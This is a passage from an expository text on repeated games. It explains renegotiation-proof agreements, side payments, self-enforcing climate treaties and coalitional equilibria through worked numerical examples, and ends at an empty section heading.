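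The firms do best by taking turns to advertise heavily, which earns them 3 per period in total. To punish firm 1, they have it choose high while firm 2 chooses dirty, so firm 1 loses 2 and firm 2 earns 2. After a while they switch to taking turns so that firm 1 averages 1 and firm 2 averages 2. In the first phase the firms earn nothing in total, 3 less per period than they could have. But firm 2 averages 2 throughout, and no weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would give it more, so it has no reason to accept any credible proposal to end the punishment.

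Patient firms that compete on price have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. An efficient punishment is impossible, because the punisher would have to charge the monopoly price and the offender could undercut it. Any punishment therefore wastes some of the total profit of 1. A wasteful punishment can be strongly renegotiation-proof only if the punisher gets about 0.682, the most possible in any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. Otherwise, another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both firms. The offender must then get less than the remaining 0.318. But if the punisher prices so as to earn 0.682, the offender can always get at least 0.318 by cheating again, so no punishment meets both conditions. Farrell and Maskin prove this for a single agreement meant to work at every discount factor δ near 1, and state that it also holds at each such δ separately.

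They concede that the definition may be too strict. It rejects an agreement if a weakly renegotiation-proof alternative dominates some part of it, even though the players might not believe in that alternative either. Bernheim and Ray instead keep a set of agreements if it dominates every set that dominates it, either directly or through a chain of other sets. At least one set always meets this condition, but two sets that dominate each other can both survive, and then it is unclear why the players should trust one more than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, this version sometimes allows only cyclic behaviour at intermediate discount factors.

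David Pearce proposed a different test in 1987. It allows one part of an agreement to be better for both players than another, and lets the players drop a punishment only for an agreement whose worst part would be better for both. This makes sense if they realise that any new agreement will need punishments too. Grim punishment fails even this test if δ is above 1/3, because both players average more than 0 even at the worst point of the penance plan.

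Forgiveness may also be risky. In a 1989 model by Geir Asheim, any player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. If the victim agrees to skip a punishment, she can then cheat the offender and demand a return to the original terms. Under those terms, neither of them was doing what they should, so nobody is punished. An offender who expects this may prefer to take his punishment. *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that players distrust the promises of anyone who has cheated early in the game. This assumption allows much more cooperation in some games, but in others it rules out efficient equilibria however patient the players are.

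### Proposals that backfire

Farrell and Maskin assume that players make any change that would benefit them both, and do not model the negotiation. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask what happens if one player proposes such a change and the other turns it down.

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma and have settled into a pattern that gives each an average of 0.5. Ann could propose permanent cooperation, which would give them 2 each. But their social norm rewards anyone who rejects such a proposal. If Bob says no, they switch to a pattern that gives him 2.6 and Ann 0.2. Bob would therefore refuse, and Ann would get 0.2 instead of 0.5, so she doesn't propose it. Bob doesn't propose it either, for the same reason.

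Safronov and Strulovici compare this to offering a bribe. A bribe would benefit both the person who offers it and the person who takes it, but if the second person refuses and reports it, the first can be ruined and the second rewarded. Similarly, people who question a wasteful tradition may lose their standing to those who defend it.

In the formal model, one player may get a chance at the end of each period to propose a new plan for the rest of the game. If the other accepts, they carry it out. If the other refuses, the norm determines what happens next, and this response must also withstand further proposals. The 2018 paper calls an agreement that survives in this way a *contestable norm*.

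The punishments that can survive renegotiation depend on how far the players' interests conflict. A player's floor is what she gets in the outcome that is best for the other player, among outcomes that give both at least their guaranteed minimum. If the players are patient and have frequent chances to make proposals, they can sustain any feasible payoffs above both floors, and none below either floor.

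In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for Bob gives him 8/3 and Ann 0, so her floor is 0, and so is his. Renegotiation then rules out almost nothing that the folk theorem allowed, and even a miserable average of 0.1 each can last. In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is best for both, so both floors are 9 and nothing worse survives. (The model assumes that players carry out a proposal once they have accepted it, which is exactly what Aumann doubted about the stag hunt.)

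If opportunities to talk are scarcer, the requirement is looser. Let $m_i$ be player $i$'s guaranteed minimum, $f_i$ her floor, and $q$ the expected number of chances to make a proposal in $1/(1-\delta)$ periods, counting both players' chances. Sustainable payoffs must then give her at least

$$m_i + \frac{q}{2+q}\,(f_i - m_i).$$

Each hunter can guarantee himself 7 by catching hares. A norm has to give each hunter at least 8 when $q = 2$ and at least 8.8 when $q = 18$.

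Weak renegotiation-proofness would rule out many of these norms, because some of their continuations dominate others. Safronov and Strulovici think this is the wrong test, since a bad continuation can persist as long as the norm rewards whoever turns down an offer to leave it. I find this convincing as an explanation of how a bad agreement *could* last, but it doesn't show that one will. Ann and Bob could just as consistently have a norm of welcoming proposals, and then they would get 2 each.

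Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, reject such rewards for refusing. They assume that what the players do after a failed negotiation does not depend on who made the offer, what it was, or who turned it down. Bob then gains nothing by refusing to cooperate, since he would get the same if Ann had said nothing. Equilibria that meet their conditions exist for every discount factor, and all of them generate the same welfare.

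So the dispute is about whether people hold a rejected offer against the person who made it. They plausibly do in a relationship with strong taboos, but this is harder to imagine between two firms whose lawyers exchange drafts every week.

### What side payments change

If the players can make side payments, they will replace the penance with a fine. During the penance, the offender gets −1 and the victim gets 3, for a total of 2. If both cooperate instead and he pays her 2, he gets 0 and she gets 4, so each is better off by 1.

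The size of the fine depends on how the players bargain. In an early draft of Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, players negotiate at the start of each period, choose the best plan available and split the gain over not agreeing. Suppose the offender must do the penance if the players fail to agree after an offence. This threat depends on who cheated, not on who rejected an offer, so it satisfies Miller and Watson's rule. An agreement is worth 2 more in total than the penance, so with an equal split each player gains 1. The offender therefore pays a fine of exactly 2, and cooperation resumes at once.

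With side payments, cheating brings a gain of 1 and a fine of 2 one period later, so δ must be at least 1/2. By the same calculation, the offender would be willing to do the penance if negotiations broke down. The threshold is higher than the 1/3 needed without side payments because the offender keeps half of what the pair saves by avoiding the penance, which makes his punishment milder. But the players no longer waste anything after an offence.

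Side payments can also protect bad norms. Without money, the hunters' interests in the stag hunt coincide, so a norm can't reward one of them for rejecting a good proposal. Suppose instead that they can pay each other, and that they currently hunt stag only occasionally and average 7.5 each. If one proposes hunting stag every time and the other refuses, then under the norm they hunt stag every time anyway, but the proposer pays the other 1.8 per hunt. The proposer gets 7.2 and the other gets 10.8. Neither makes the proposal, because 7.2 is less than the 7.5 they get now. Safronov and Strulovici conclude that taking money away can make a norm more efficient. They note that under Miller and Watson's rule, unlimited transfers lead to efficiency instead.

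Fines also don't determine who has more bargaining power in later negotiations. Suppose a supplier could move its factory next door to its only large customer. The move would save both of them money, but the supplier would then find it hard to sell to anyone else, and the customer could demand a lower price. Economists call this *hold-up*, and it may stop the supplier from moving. Goldlücke and Kranz (2022), in *Reconciling Relational Contracting and Hold-up*, show that theories which select Pareto-optimal equilibria miss this problem, even if they also require renegotiation-proofness, because the best equilibrium can prescribe a fair price after the move. They instead assume that the parties repeatedly negotiate their future play, so the supplier has to consider how moving would affect its bargaining position.

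Miller and Watson (2023) make a related criticism in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*. Modellers often try to represent bargaining power through details such as letting one side make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the standard approach, these details do not affect which payoffs are possible in equilibrium, so the prediction depends on which equilibrium the modeller happens to select.

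### The shortest punishment that works

In *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Safronov (2025) describes a newer model, also with Strulovici, that makes a definite prediction. Players meet only occasionally, but whenever they meet they agree to cooperate efficiently, even if this means forgiving someone. They also meet as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile, so the punishment is the shortest one that still deters cheating.

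Take two firms that share a monopoly profit of 1. A firm that undercuts the other gets almost the whole profit once, then nothing during a price war of $T$ periods, and then its usual share $s$ again. It will keep to the agreement if

$$s \ge \frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta^{T+1}}.$$

At δ = 0.9, a one-period price war would work only if each firm got at least 0.53 of the profit, which is impossible because the shares would add up to more than 1. With a two-period war, each firm needs only 0.37, and they could divide the remaining 0.26 in many ways. If the average length of a war can be between one and two periods, then at the shortest length that works, each firm needs exactly half the profit, so an equal split is the only possible division.

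Each firm's share is then proportional to what it could gain by cheating. A firm in a cartel might therefore invest in cheaper production partly to increase that gain. But when two people must each contribute to a joint project, the gain from cheating is the cost saved by not contributing, so someone who finds a cheaper way to contribute ends up with less.

The price war hurts both firms and lasts only because they cannot meet sooner to renegotiate. The prediction applies to two players who do not randomise during punishments, in games where cooperation needs an inefficient punishment. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma does not need one, because the penance can be used instead, and Safronov writes that renegotiation there "has no bite".

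### Do people renegotiate when they can?

All these theories assume that people will at least consider a change that would help them. In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang tested how promises and renegotiation affect behaviour in an experiment based on trust. Most subjects made promises and largely kept them, even when it was costly. Many did not try to renegotiate, although they had no strategic reason to hold back.

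Just having the opportunity to renegotiate affected how trustworthy the subjects were, and a successful renegotiation made them more trustworthy. Krupka and colleagues explain this by the norm of keeping one's word, which they expect a successful renegotiation to strengthen and a rejected one to weaken. This explanation fits neither Farrell and Maskin's theory, in which talking matters only because it may cancel a punishment, nor Miller and Watson's, in which a rejected offer should have no effect on what follows. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether renegotiation would break up a cartel, because the subjects were deciding whether to keep promises, not whether to forgive a cheat in a long relationship.

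Farrell and Maskin were unsure whether their definitions suit agreements with more than two parties, because a smaller group could renegotiate without the rest. Extra parties can also help, since many partners can punish the same cheater. *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement* (Ali, Miller and Yang, 2017) finds that if everyone can observe what everyone else does, renegotiation does not weaken this punishment.

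## How many parties can a renegotiation-proof treaty hold?

Members of a climate treaty cannot easily punish one offender without hurting everyone else. Their most direct response to a breach is to stop cutting their own emissions, and the extra pollution affects all countries. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the victim gains from the offender's penance, so she has no reason to cancel it. With more countries, each loses more when the others stop cutting emissions, so each is more tempted to forgive the offender.

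Suppose each of $N$ countries decides in every period whether to contribute. A contribution costs the contributor $c$ and gives every country, including the contributor, a benefit of $b$. A country that contributes alone loses ($c > b$), but every country gains if all contribute ($Nb > c$). Take 20 countries with $b = 1$ and $c = 3.5$. If all contribute, each gets 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. A country that withholds while the others contribute gets 19, and if nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

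### When all the others punish

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, extended the penance to many countries. After a breach, the violator contributes alone for one period while all the others withhold, and then everyone contributes again. Each punisher gets $b$ during that period. If they all forgave the violator, each would get $Nb - c$. They therefore prefer to punish only if

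$$b \ge Nb - c, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad N \le 1 + \frac{c}{b}.$$

In the example, the limit is 4.5, so the treaty can have at most four members. Four members normally get 0.5 each, and a punisher gets 1. Five members would normally get 1.5 each, so they would rather forgive a violator than punish it.

Barrett also allows a contribution to be worth more to countries that also contribute. If its value to them is $d \ge b$, the limit becomes $(b+c)/d$. At most four countries can sustain full cooperation when $b = 2$, $d = 3$ and $c = 10$, but up to 150 can when $b = d = 1$ and $c = 149$. According to the published version, *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), three countries are "too many" for some problems, while 200 is a small number for others.

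The treaty with 150 members achieves very little, though, because each country bears a cost of 149 for benefits of 150. When $b = d$, the limit on $N$ means that no member can gain more from full cooperation than $b$, the benefit of a single contribution. If the cost fell to 3.5, the same 150 countries could gain 146.5 each from cooperating, but the treaty could hold only four of them. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain cooperation when they need it most. His earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about resources shared by many countries.

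Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett argues that the gains from cooperation were small because every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country banned them. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, so its members can punish free-riders without damaging the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no comparable deterrent.

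Some scholars think countries comply with treaties because international law expects it rather than because they fear punishment. Barrett therefore tries a second model in which countries always keep the agreements they sign, but are free not to sign. Signatories choose together whether to contribute, and each non-signatory chooses alone.

In the example, three signatories would each lose 0.5 by contributing, so they would not contribute. Four would each gain 0.5, and none of them wants to leave, because the other three would then stop contributing. A fifth country would pay 3.5 to join and get only 1 in return. Four countries therefore sign, and the other 16 get 4 each without contributing. The most harm a member can do to the others is to act as if it had left, so a threat that stops members from leaving also stops them from cheating. Perfect compliance therefore does not increase membership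 here.

### When only a few countries punish

*Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares a global treaty with two regional ones. Under the regional scheme, if a country violates its treaty, only the other members of that treaty punish it. With the numbers above, each regional treaty can have four members, making eight in total. After a breach, the violator and the four members in the other region still contribute, so the three punishers get 5 each, compared with 4.5 if they forgave the violator.

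Under the conditions Fujita and Takashima (2016) give in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, two regional treaties can hold at most twice as many countries as one global treaty, although they write that two can hold more than twice as many. With more regions the total could keep growing, and five groups of four would cover all 20 countries.

The number of punishers doesn't have to depend on a region's size. Froyn and Hovi (2008), in *A climate agreement with full participation*, proposed a treaty in which only $m$ members withhold for one period after a breach, while everyone else contributes, including the violator. This leaves $N - m$ contributors. A punisher gets $b(N-m)$, compared with $Nb - c$ if it forgives, so it prefers to punish if

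$$mb \le c.$$

Cheating saves a country $c$ and costs it its own benefit of $b$, for an immediate gain of $c - b$. In the next period it loses $mb$, because $m$ other countries withhold. Cheating therefore does not pay if

$$\delta mb \ge c - b.$$

Neither condition depends on the number of members $N$. In the example, the number of punishers must be three. If there were four, each would lose 4 in benefits to save 3.5, and two could take only 2 from a violator that had gained 2.5. Three are enough if $3\delta \ge 2.5$, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. All 20 countries can then cooperate, and three punishers would be enough even for 200. The violator is also willing to do its penance, since by refusing it would save 2.5 now but lose 3 in the next period.

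During the punishment, the three punishers get 17 each. The violator gets 13.5, and so do the other 16 countries, which did nothing wrong. Each of those 16 would gain 3 if everyone forgave the violator. The agreement is still weakly renegotiation-proof, because the punishers would each lose 0.5 by forgiving and can refuse.

Barrett considered this type of punishment in an appendix and rejected it. He required that none of the innocent countries want to cancel the punishment, whereas Farrell and Maskin's test is satisfied if one of them objects to cancelling it. He then tried a looser version in which the innocent countries can compensate one another, and reached the same limit on membership. In the example, cancelling the punishment would gain the 16 bystanders 48 in total and lose the punishers only 1.5, so a payment of 0.1 from each bystander would buy the punishers' consent. Full participation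 therefore depends on countries being unable to pay each other to cancel the punishment.

Another option is for every country to join but contribute less. Fujita and Takashima describe such a treaty from a 2002 paper by Barrett that allows partial contributions. Very patient countries can sustain a payoff of up to $b^2(N-1)/c$ each, or about 5.4 in the example, by making a third of the full contribution. After a breach, the violator contributes fully and the others reduce their contributions slightly, from about 0.33 to 0.29 each. The violator's extra contribution makes up for most of the reduction, and the others save on costs, so they have no reason to forgive the violator.

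The results for the example are as follows:

| Treaty | Members | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other members punish | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Two regional treaties | 8 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Everyone makes a partial effort | 20 | up to 5.4 | no outsiders |
| Three members punish | 20 | 16.5 | no outsiders |

The last row does not depend on contributions being all or nothing. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009) proved in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* that when countries can choose any level of emissions, an efficient treaty among all of them can still be weakly renegotiation-proof if the discount factor is high enough.

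However, Froyn and Hovi's rule punishes a country only if it was the sole violator. If two countries withhold together, each gets 18 instead of 16.5, and neither is punished. Neither wants to back out, since contributing would bring it only 15.5. The treaty could deter this by punishing joint violators in the same way, because each gains 1.5 from the breach and would lose 3 in the next period.

### Redistributing the work after a shortfall

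A treaty can also punish a violator without reducing the total effort. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed that the violator should do more in the next period and the others correspondingly less. Each country starts with an agreed target $q_i^*$. If it contributes less than it owes in period $t$, the difference is its shortfall $d_i(t)$, and contributing more than it owes earns no credit. Its obligation in the next period is

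$$\ell_i(t+1) = q_i^* + \alpha\,[d_i(t) - \bar d(t)],$$

where $\bar d(t)$ is the average shortfall and α is a fixed compensation factor. The adjustments add up to zero, so the total obligation never changes.

For example, four countries have each agreed to cut emissions by 10 units, and α is 1.2. One of them cuts only 6, so its shortfall is 4 and the average shortfall across the four is 1. It now owes 10 + 1.2 × 3 = 13.6 units, and each of the others owes 8.8. The total owed is still 40. If everyone complies, the obligations return to 10 each in the following period.

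Suppose that at the target, one more unit costs 4 and gives each country a benefit of 1. The total of 40 is best for the group, because the cost of another unit would equal the four countries' combined benefit. The violator saves at most 16 by falling 4 units short and loses at least 4 in benefits, so it gains at most 12. In the next period, its extra 3.6 units cost it 14.4. At a discount factor of 5/6, that is equivalent to a cost of 12 today, which is just enough to cancel the largest possible gain.

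The same factor also deters groups. If two countries each fall short by 4, they gain at most 16 together. Each then owes an extra 2.4 units. This lowers their joint payoff by 19.2, a loss again worth 16 today. Heitzig and colleagues prove that if all countries benefit equally, a factor of $1/\delta$ or more makes deviation unprofitable for any group, after any history. The agreement is therefore a strong equilibrium at every point in the game.

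It is also strongly renegotiation-proof. The total contribution is the best possible whatever has happened before, so no change could benefit everyone, even with side payments. This is not possible in the all-or-nothing game, where full cooperation already requires everyone to contribute as much as they can. The violator can't contribute more as punishment, so a punishment always reduces the total.

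The Kyoto Protocol included part of this scheme. A country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period, but the other countries' obligations did not fall. Heitzig and colleagues point out that total obligations would then exceed the best level, giving all parties a reason to renegotiate. A country that never met its obligations would also face no consequences.

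Under Heitzig and colleagues' own scheme, the consequences of persistent violations can become extreme. If one of the four countries contributes nothing period after period, it owes 19 units in the second period and about 27 in the third, while the others each owe 7 and then 4.3. By the fifth period, the others' obligations are below zero, so they would have to emit more than if there had never been a treaty. Heitzig and colleagues assume that contributions have no upper or lower limit, so the losses from continued violations can grow indefinitely. If the possible losses are limited, whether the scheme can deter large shortfalls depends on the costs, the benefits and the countries' patience.

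The scheme also needs equal marginal costs in all countries, which an efficient market in emission permits could provide. It doesn't determine the targets, so the countries have to agree on how to divide the 40 units before they start, and that may be the hardest part of the negotiation.

### Detection, patience and leaving

All these repeated-game schemes require countries to see what the others contributed and respond in the next period, which may take years. Kyoto's first commitment period lasted five years, and Fujita and Takashima note that violations would come to light no earlier than two to three years after it ended.

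The delay matters because three punishers can deter cheating only if a country values the loss at 5/6 or more of its full amount. Countries can therefore discount the future at up to 20 per cent a year if the punishment comes one year after the breach, but at only about 2.3 per cent if it comes after eight years. Adding punishers would not help, because a fourth would make forgiving more attractive than punishing.

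Most of these models also assume that emissions have effects only in the period they are released, although greenhouse gases accumulate. Fujita and Takashima report that Kratzsch and colleagues found in 2012 that punishment by a few members can still sustain broad or even full participation when gases build up. Such a treaty is easier to reach for gases that stay in the atmosphere longer.

Patience does not help if the game has a known last period. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes deposits that build up during the game, so players still have something to lose near the end. In its basic version, everyone stops contributing after a breach. With a milder punishment that it also considers, $k$ of the $n$ players carry on. Each contribution is one unit, and all $n$ players equally share λ times the total, so a violator gets $\lambda k/n$ per period without contributing. With eight players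 and λ = 4, a violator gets 2 per period if four continue, but nothing if everyone stops. The milder punishment therefore requires a larger final reward for cooperating. The players also need someone they trust to hold the deposits.

Finally, a country may leave for good. In the repeated game, leaving a treaty is the same as breaking it. Under Froyn and Hovi's rule, three countries would withhold for as long as the departed country refused to contribute. The departed country would get 16 per period instead of the 16.5 it got as a member, so a patient country would slightly prefer to stay. The three would be willing to keep withholding, because each gets 16 by doing so and would get 15.5 by contributing.

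In other models, a country loses much more by leaving. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) observes that models based on cooperative game theory obtain a treaty among all countries by assuming that any deviation destroys it completely. Under that assumption, a country that left in the example would lose all of its 16.5. But the other 19 could continue without it and still get 15.5 each, so they would have little reason to let the treaty collapse.

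## Can promises and punishments stop subgroups from breaking away?

If a treaty punishes only countries that cheat alone, two countries can escape punishment by cheating together. In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) ask which long-term agreements can deter joint violations as well as individual ones.

In each period of their model, the players settle on an *alternative*, which might be a set of prices, a division of money or a list of who shares a room with whom. A *plan* specifies a default alternative for every history. The default takes effect unless a coalition *blocks* it and chooses another alternative within its power. For example, a majority of voters might be able to choose any policy, whereas two flatmates can agree to share a room but can't make a third person live with them. Everyone sees who blocked and what they chose, and the next period's default can depend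 on both.

Let $v_i(a)$ be player $i$'s payoff from alternative $a$ in one period, and let $U_i(h)$ be her average payoff from following the plan after history $h$. If coalition $S$ blocks and chooses $a'$, her average payoff from the next period onwards is $U_i(h,a',S)$. The block is profitable if

$$(1-\delta)\,v_i(a') + \delta\,U_i(h,a',S) > U_i(h) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

A *perfect coalitional equilibrium* is a plan that no coalition can profitably block after any history. If the players care only about the present (δ = 0), such a plan can produce only outcomes in the core, but patient players can sustain many more.

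### Three people and a room for two

Ann, Bella and Carol decide each month which two of them will share a room. Their monthly payoffs are as follows:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they chose only once, no arrangement would be stable. When Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both rather live with each other. When Bella and Carol share, Carol would rather live with Ann, and Ann would rather live with Carol than alone. When Ann and Carol share, Ann and Bella would both rather live with each other again.

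Now suppose the plan is for Ann and Bella to share every month. If Bella leaves Ann for Carol, Ann and Carol share from the next month on, and Bella lives alone. By leaving, Bella gets 3 once and 1 in every later month, so she stays if

$$3(1-\delta) + \delta \le 2, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Carol would gain if Bella left, getting 2 in the first month and 3 from then on instead of 1. But she can't move in with Bella unless Bella agrees, so deterring Bella is enough.

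The punishment must also be stable. While Ann and Carol share, Ann might leave Carol for Bella. If she does, the plan has Bella and Carol share afterwards while Ann lives alone. If Carol then leaves Bella for Ann, Carol lives alone next. In each arrangement, the person living with her second choice faces the same calculation as Bella, so δ ≥ 1/2 is enough to deter her from leaving.

The flatmates need to know who left whom. If Ann and Bella end up living apart, that alone does not show which of them walked out.

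### Punishing one member of a group

The plan for the three flatmates is a scapegoat strategy, like the one that made a single shop take the rubbish bins. Ali and Liu show how to build such a strategy for repeated games in general. It designates one member of each coalition and punishes only her if the coalition blocks.

Unless two players have exactly the same interests, sufficiently patient players can use promises and punishments to sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold her to, even when groups can deviate. The folk theorem gives the same range of payoffs when only individuals can deviate.

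For the three players who divide 1 unit by majority vote, the core is empty if they vote only once, but if they vote in every period, they can agree on 1/3 each. If two of them take everything, one of those two becomes the scapegoat and gets nothing from then on, while the other two players get 1/2 each. The scapegoat gets at most 1 from the deviation, an average of 1 − δ per period. If δ is at least 2/3, that is no more than the 1/3 she gets by keeping the agreement, so she refuses to deviate. The same threat lets the other two keep excluding her, because whoever defects to her side becomes the next scapegoat and gives up an average of 1/2 for at most 1 − δ.

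A scapegoat strategy fails against players with identical interests, because any punishment for one punishes the other equally and so can't be used to turn them against each other. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose X, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing Y for ever is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, but it is not a perfect coalitional equilibrium. Let $w$ be the lowest average payoff in any perfect coalitional equilibrium. The pair can always choose X today, which gives each of them 1 now and at least $w$ later. They refrain only if $w \ge (1-\delta) + \delta w$, which requires $w$ to be at least 1, so they choose X in every period.

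Two players have identical interests in this sense if one player's payoff is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. They then act as a single player, and no agreement can give them less than they could guarantee themselves by acting together.

Even a slight difference between them removes this protection if they are patient enough. Suppose that when the first player chooses X and the second chooses Y, the first loses a small amount ε and the second gains ε. Ali and Liu show that patient players can now end up with average payoffs close to 0. But they need to be very patient. The two players' payoffs never differ by more than 2ε, so a plan can hardly hurt one without hurting the other. Repeating the calculation with this difference shows that neither player can average less than

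$$1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\delta}.$$

For ε = 0.01, this minimum is 0.8 when δ = 0.9, but it is below zero when δ = 0.99 and no longer protects them. Close allies are therefore vulnerable to a scapegoat strategy only if they care a great deal about the distant future.

Punishing everyone alike gives the players a common interest in ending the punishment. Grim punishment in the prisoner's dilemma fails for this reason at every discount factor. More generally, Ali and Liu prove that a plan under which all players always act alike works only if the best outcome in which they act alike is already in the core, in which case the plan needs no punishments.

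The penance passes the test if δ is at least 1/3, because it deters each player from deviating alone and every stage of it is Pareto-efficient.

### Open and secret payments

Side payments might solve the deviators' problem if those who gain from a block can compensate the scapegoat. Whether they can depends on whether outsiders see the payment.

In one of Ali and Liu's examples, a firm buys up to 10 units per period from two suppliers. Each unit is worth \$1 to the firm and costs nothing to make, and either supplier could provide all 10. In a single period, the only outcome in the core gives the firm the whole \$10, because it can always threaten to buy from the other supplier.

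Suppose the firm has agreed to keep \$4 and give each supplier \$3. The discount factor is 2/3. The firm might try to make a separate deal with one supplier and cut out the other. If everyone can see the terms, the plan can choose its scapegoat accordingly:

- If the firm keeps at least \$4 under the deal, the firm takes everything from the next period on. The supplier gets at most \$6 once, an average of \$2, so it refuses.
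- If the firm keeps less than \$4, everyone ignores the deal and returns to the agreement. The firm has lost money, so it refuses.

If the terms are secret, the plan can respond only to whether the two made a deal. Suppose the firm takes everything in later periods, whatever the terms were. The firm can then give the supplier the entire \$10 today. The supplier averages \$3.33 instead of \$3, and the firm averages \$6.67 instead of \$4.

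No other punishment solves the problem. The firm and either supplier can produce \$10 together in any period, and a secret payment lets them divide any joint gain so that both benefit. Each pair must therefore get the full \$10 under any lasting agreement, which leaves nothing for the other supplier. This applies to both pairs, so neither supplier gets anything and the firm takes everything.

Ali and Liu prove that, in general, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above their individual minimums if payments are public. This holds even for players whose interests would otherwise be identical, because a payment makes one better off at the other's expense. They also prove that if payments are secret, a coalition can guarantee itself at least the total it could secure as a single player.

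In the majority vote, this rules out every agreement. If each pair can make secret payments, each pair must get the whole unit, which is impossible.

Secret payments can also restore one player's power to take everything. Suppose three players divide a dollar, and player 1 can veto any change but needs another player's vote to make a change. In a single period, only outcomes that give player 1 the whole dollar are in the core. If the game repeats, the players can sustain an equal split by threatening to give player 1 everything after any deviation. Even if player 1 offers player 2 the whole dollar today, player 2 gets nothing afterward, so his average payoff is 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. He refuses if δ is at least 2/3, since the equal split gives him 1/3. But if player 1 can secretly exchange payments with each of the others, he gets the whole dollar in every period.

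### What happens when wages are secret

Ali and Liu apply these results to Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of the labour market, in which firms compete for workers. A firm that poaches workers forms a coalition with them. If only the firm and its workers know their wages, they can divide the gain secretly. Then only outcomes in the core of the one-period market can last, however patient everyone is.

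For example, suppose the four best jobs are spread over at least two firms, and four identical workers are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7 in them. A fifth worker would be worth 6. In the core, each worker gets between 6 and 7, so the workers get 24 to 28 of the total of 34, and the firms get the remaining 6 to 10.

If the workers are instead worth 10, 8, 6 and 4, and a fifth would be worth 2, each worker gets only 2 to 4. The total falls to 28, but the firms' share rises to between 12 and 20. The wage depends on the value of the last worker hired, so the firms gain when that value falls faster than the workers' average value.

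With public wages, either side can do much better. Workers could agree to hold out for almost the whole surplus, and each would refuse a poacher's tempting offer because accepting it would bring wages back down for good. Firms could instead agree to pay very little and not poach, because poaching would start a salary war. Workers can gain more from transparency in the market where their value falls quickly, and firms can gain more where it falls slowly.

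These results don't determine which side would succeed in colluding, so we can't infer from them who benefits from a pay transparency law. Ali and Liu cite a 2023 bargaining model by Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson in which transparency hurts workers.

### What can deviators agree on?

In Ali and Liu's model, deviators agree only on what to do in the current period. Aumann's 1959 definition of strong equilibrium gives them more power by letting them commit to a strategy for the rest of a repeated game. Ariel Rubinstein's 1980 concept of *strong perfect equilibrium* imposes Aumann's requirement after every history.

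The arrangement between Ann and Bella fails this stricter test. Bella and Carol could commit to living together for good, which would raise Bella's payoff from 2 to 3 and Carol's from 1 to 2. But without an enforcer, Bella would be unwise to rely on Carol's promise, because Carol would rather live with Ann.

Even an agreement for one period may not be credible. Suppose two players always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They could agree to cooperate just once and then return to defecting, so permanent defection is not a perfect coalitional equilibrium. But each would break the agreement, since defecting would not affect what happens afterwards.

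Ali and Liu therefore also define *perfect coalition-proof equilibrium*, which counts a block only if no smaller group within the coalition has a credible plan to depart from it in the same period. Permanent defection satisfies this definition. Every perfect coalitional equilibrium does too, because the new definition counts fewer deviations. When players are patient, the two definitions allow essentially the same payoffs.

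The more important assumption is that deviators can agree to depart from the plan today but can't change what everyone expects to happen later. This is reasonable when somebody benefits from the punishment. If Bella leaves Ann for Carol, she would like Carol to stay with her the next month, but Carol and Ann both prefer to carry out the plan. The firm that gets \$10 after a separate deal also has no reason to go back to \$4.

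This argument is less convincing when an agreement is bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a perfect coalitional equilibrium can leave patient players with an average of 0.1 each. They could agree to cooperate today, but Ann will refuse if the plan then punishes her. If they could also agree to abandon the plan, they would cooperate for ever and get 2 each. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test rules out the agreement that gives them 0.1. Ali and Liu's general method for building punishments has a similar weakness. It starts by holding the scapegoat to her minimum payoff, which may hurt the punishers too, so everyone might prefer to skip that stage.

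In a theory that Joseph Greenberg applied to repeated games in 1989, a *standard of behaviour* specifies which future paths of play are acceptable after each history. Players are cautious, so a coalition deviates only if all its members gain under every acceptable path that could follow. The standard is stable if no coalition has reason to deviate from an acceptable path and, for every other path, some coalition does. Ali and Liu (2026), in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, consider standards that accept the same paths after every history. They prove that the largest stable one contains exactly the paths that can arise in perfect coalitional equilibria, where players know which path will follow each deviation.

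The two approaches agree because one reluctant member is enough to stop a coalition. The harshest threat a plan can contain against her is the acceptable path that is worst for her, and a cautious player fears that path even without the threat. But neither approach allows deviators to hope that they can negotiate a better agreement themselves.

### Villagers who insure one another

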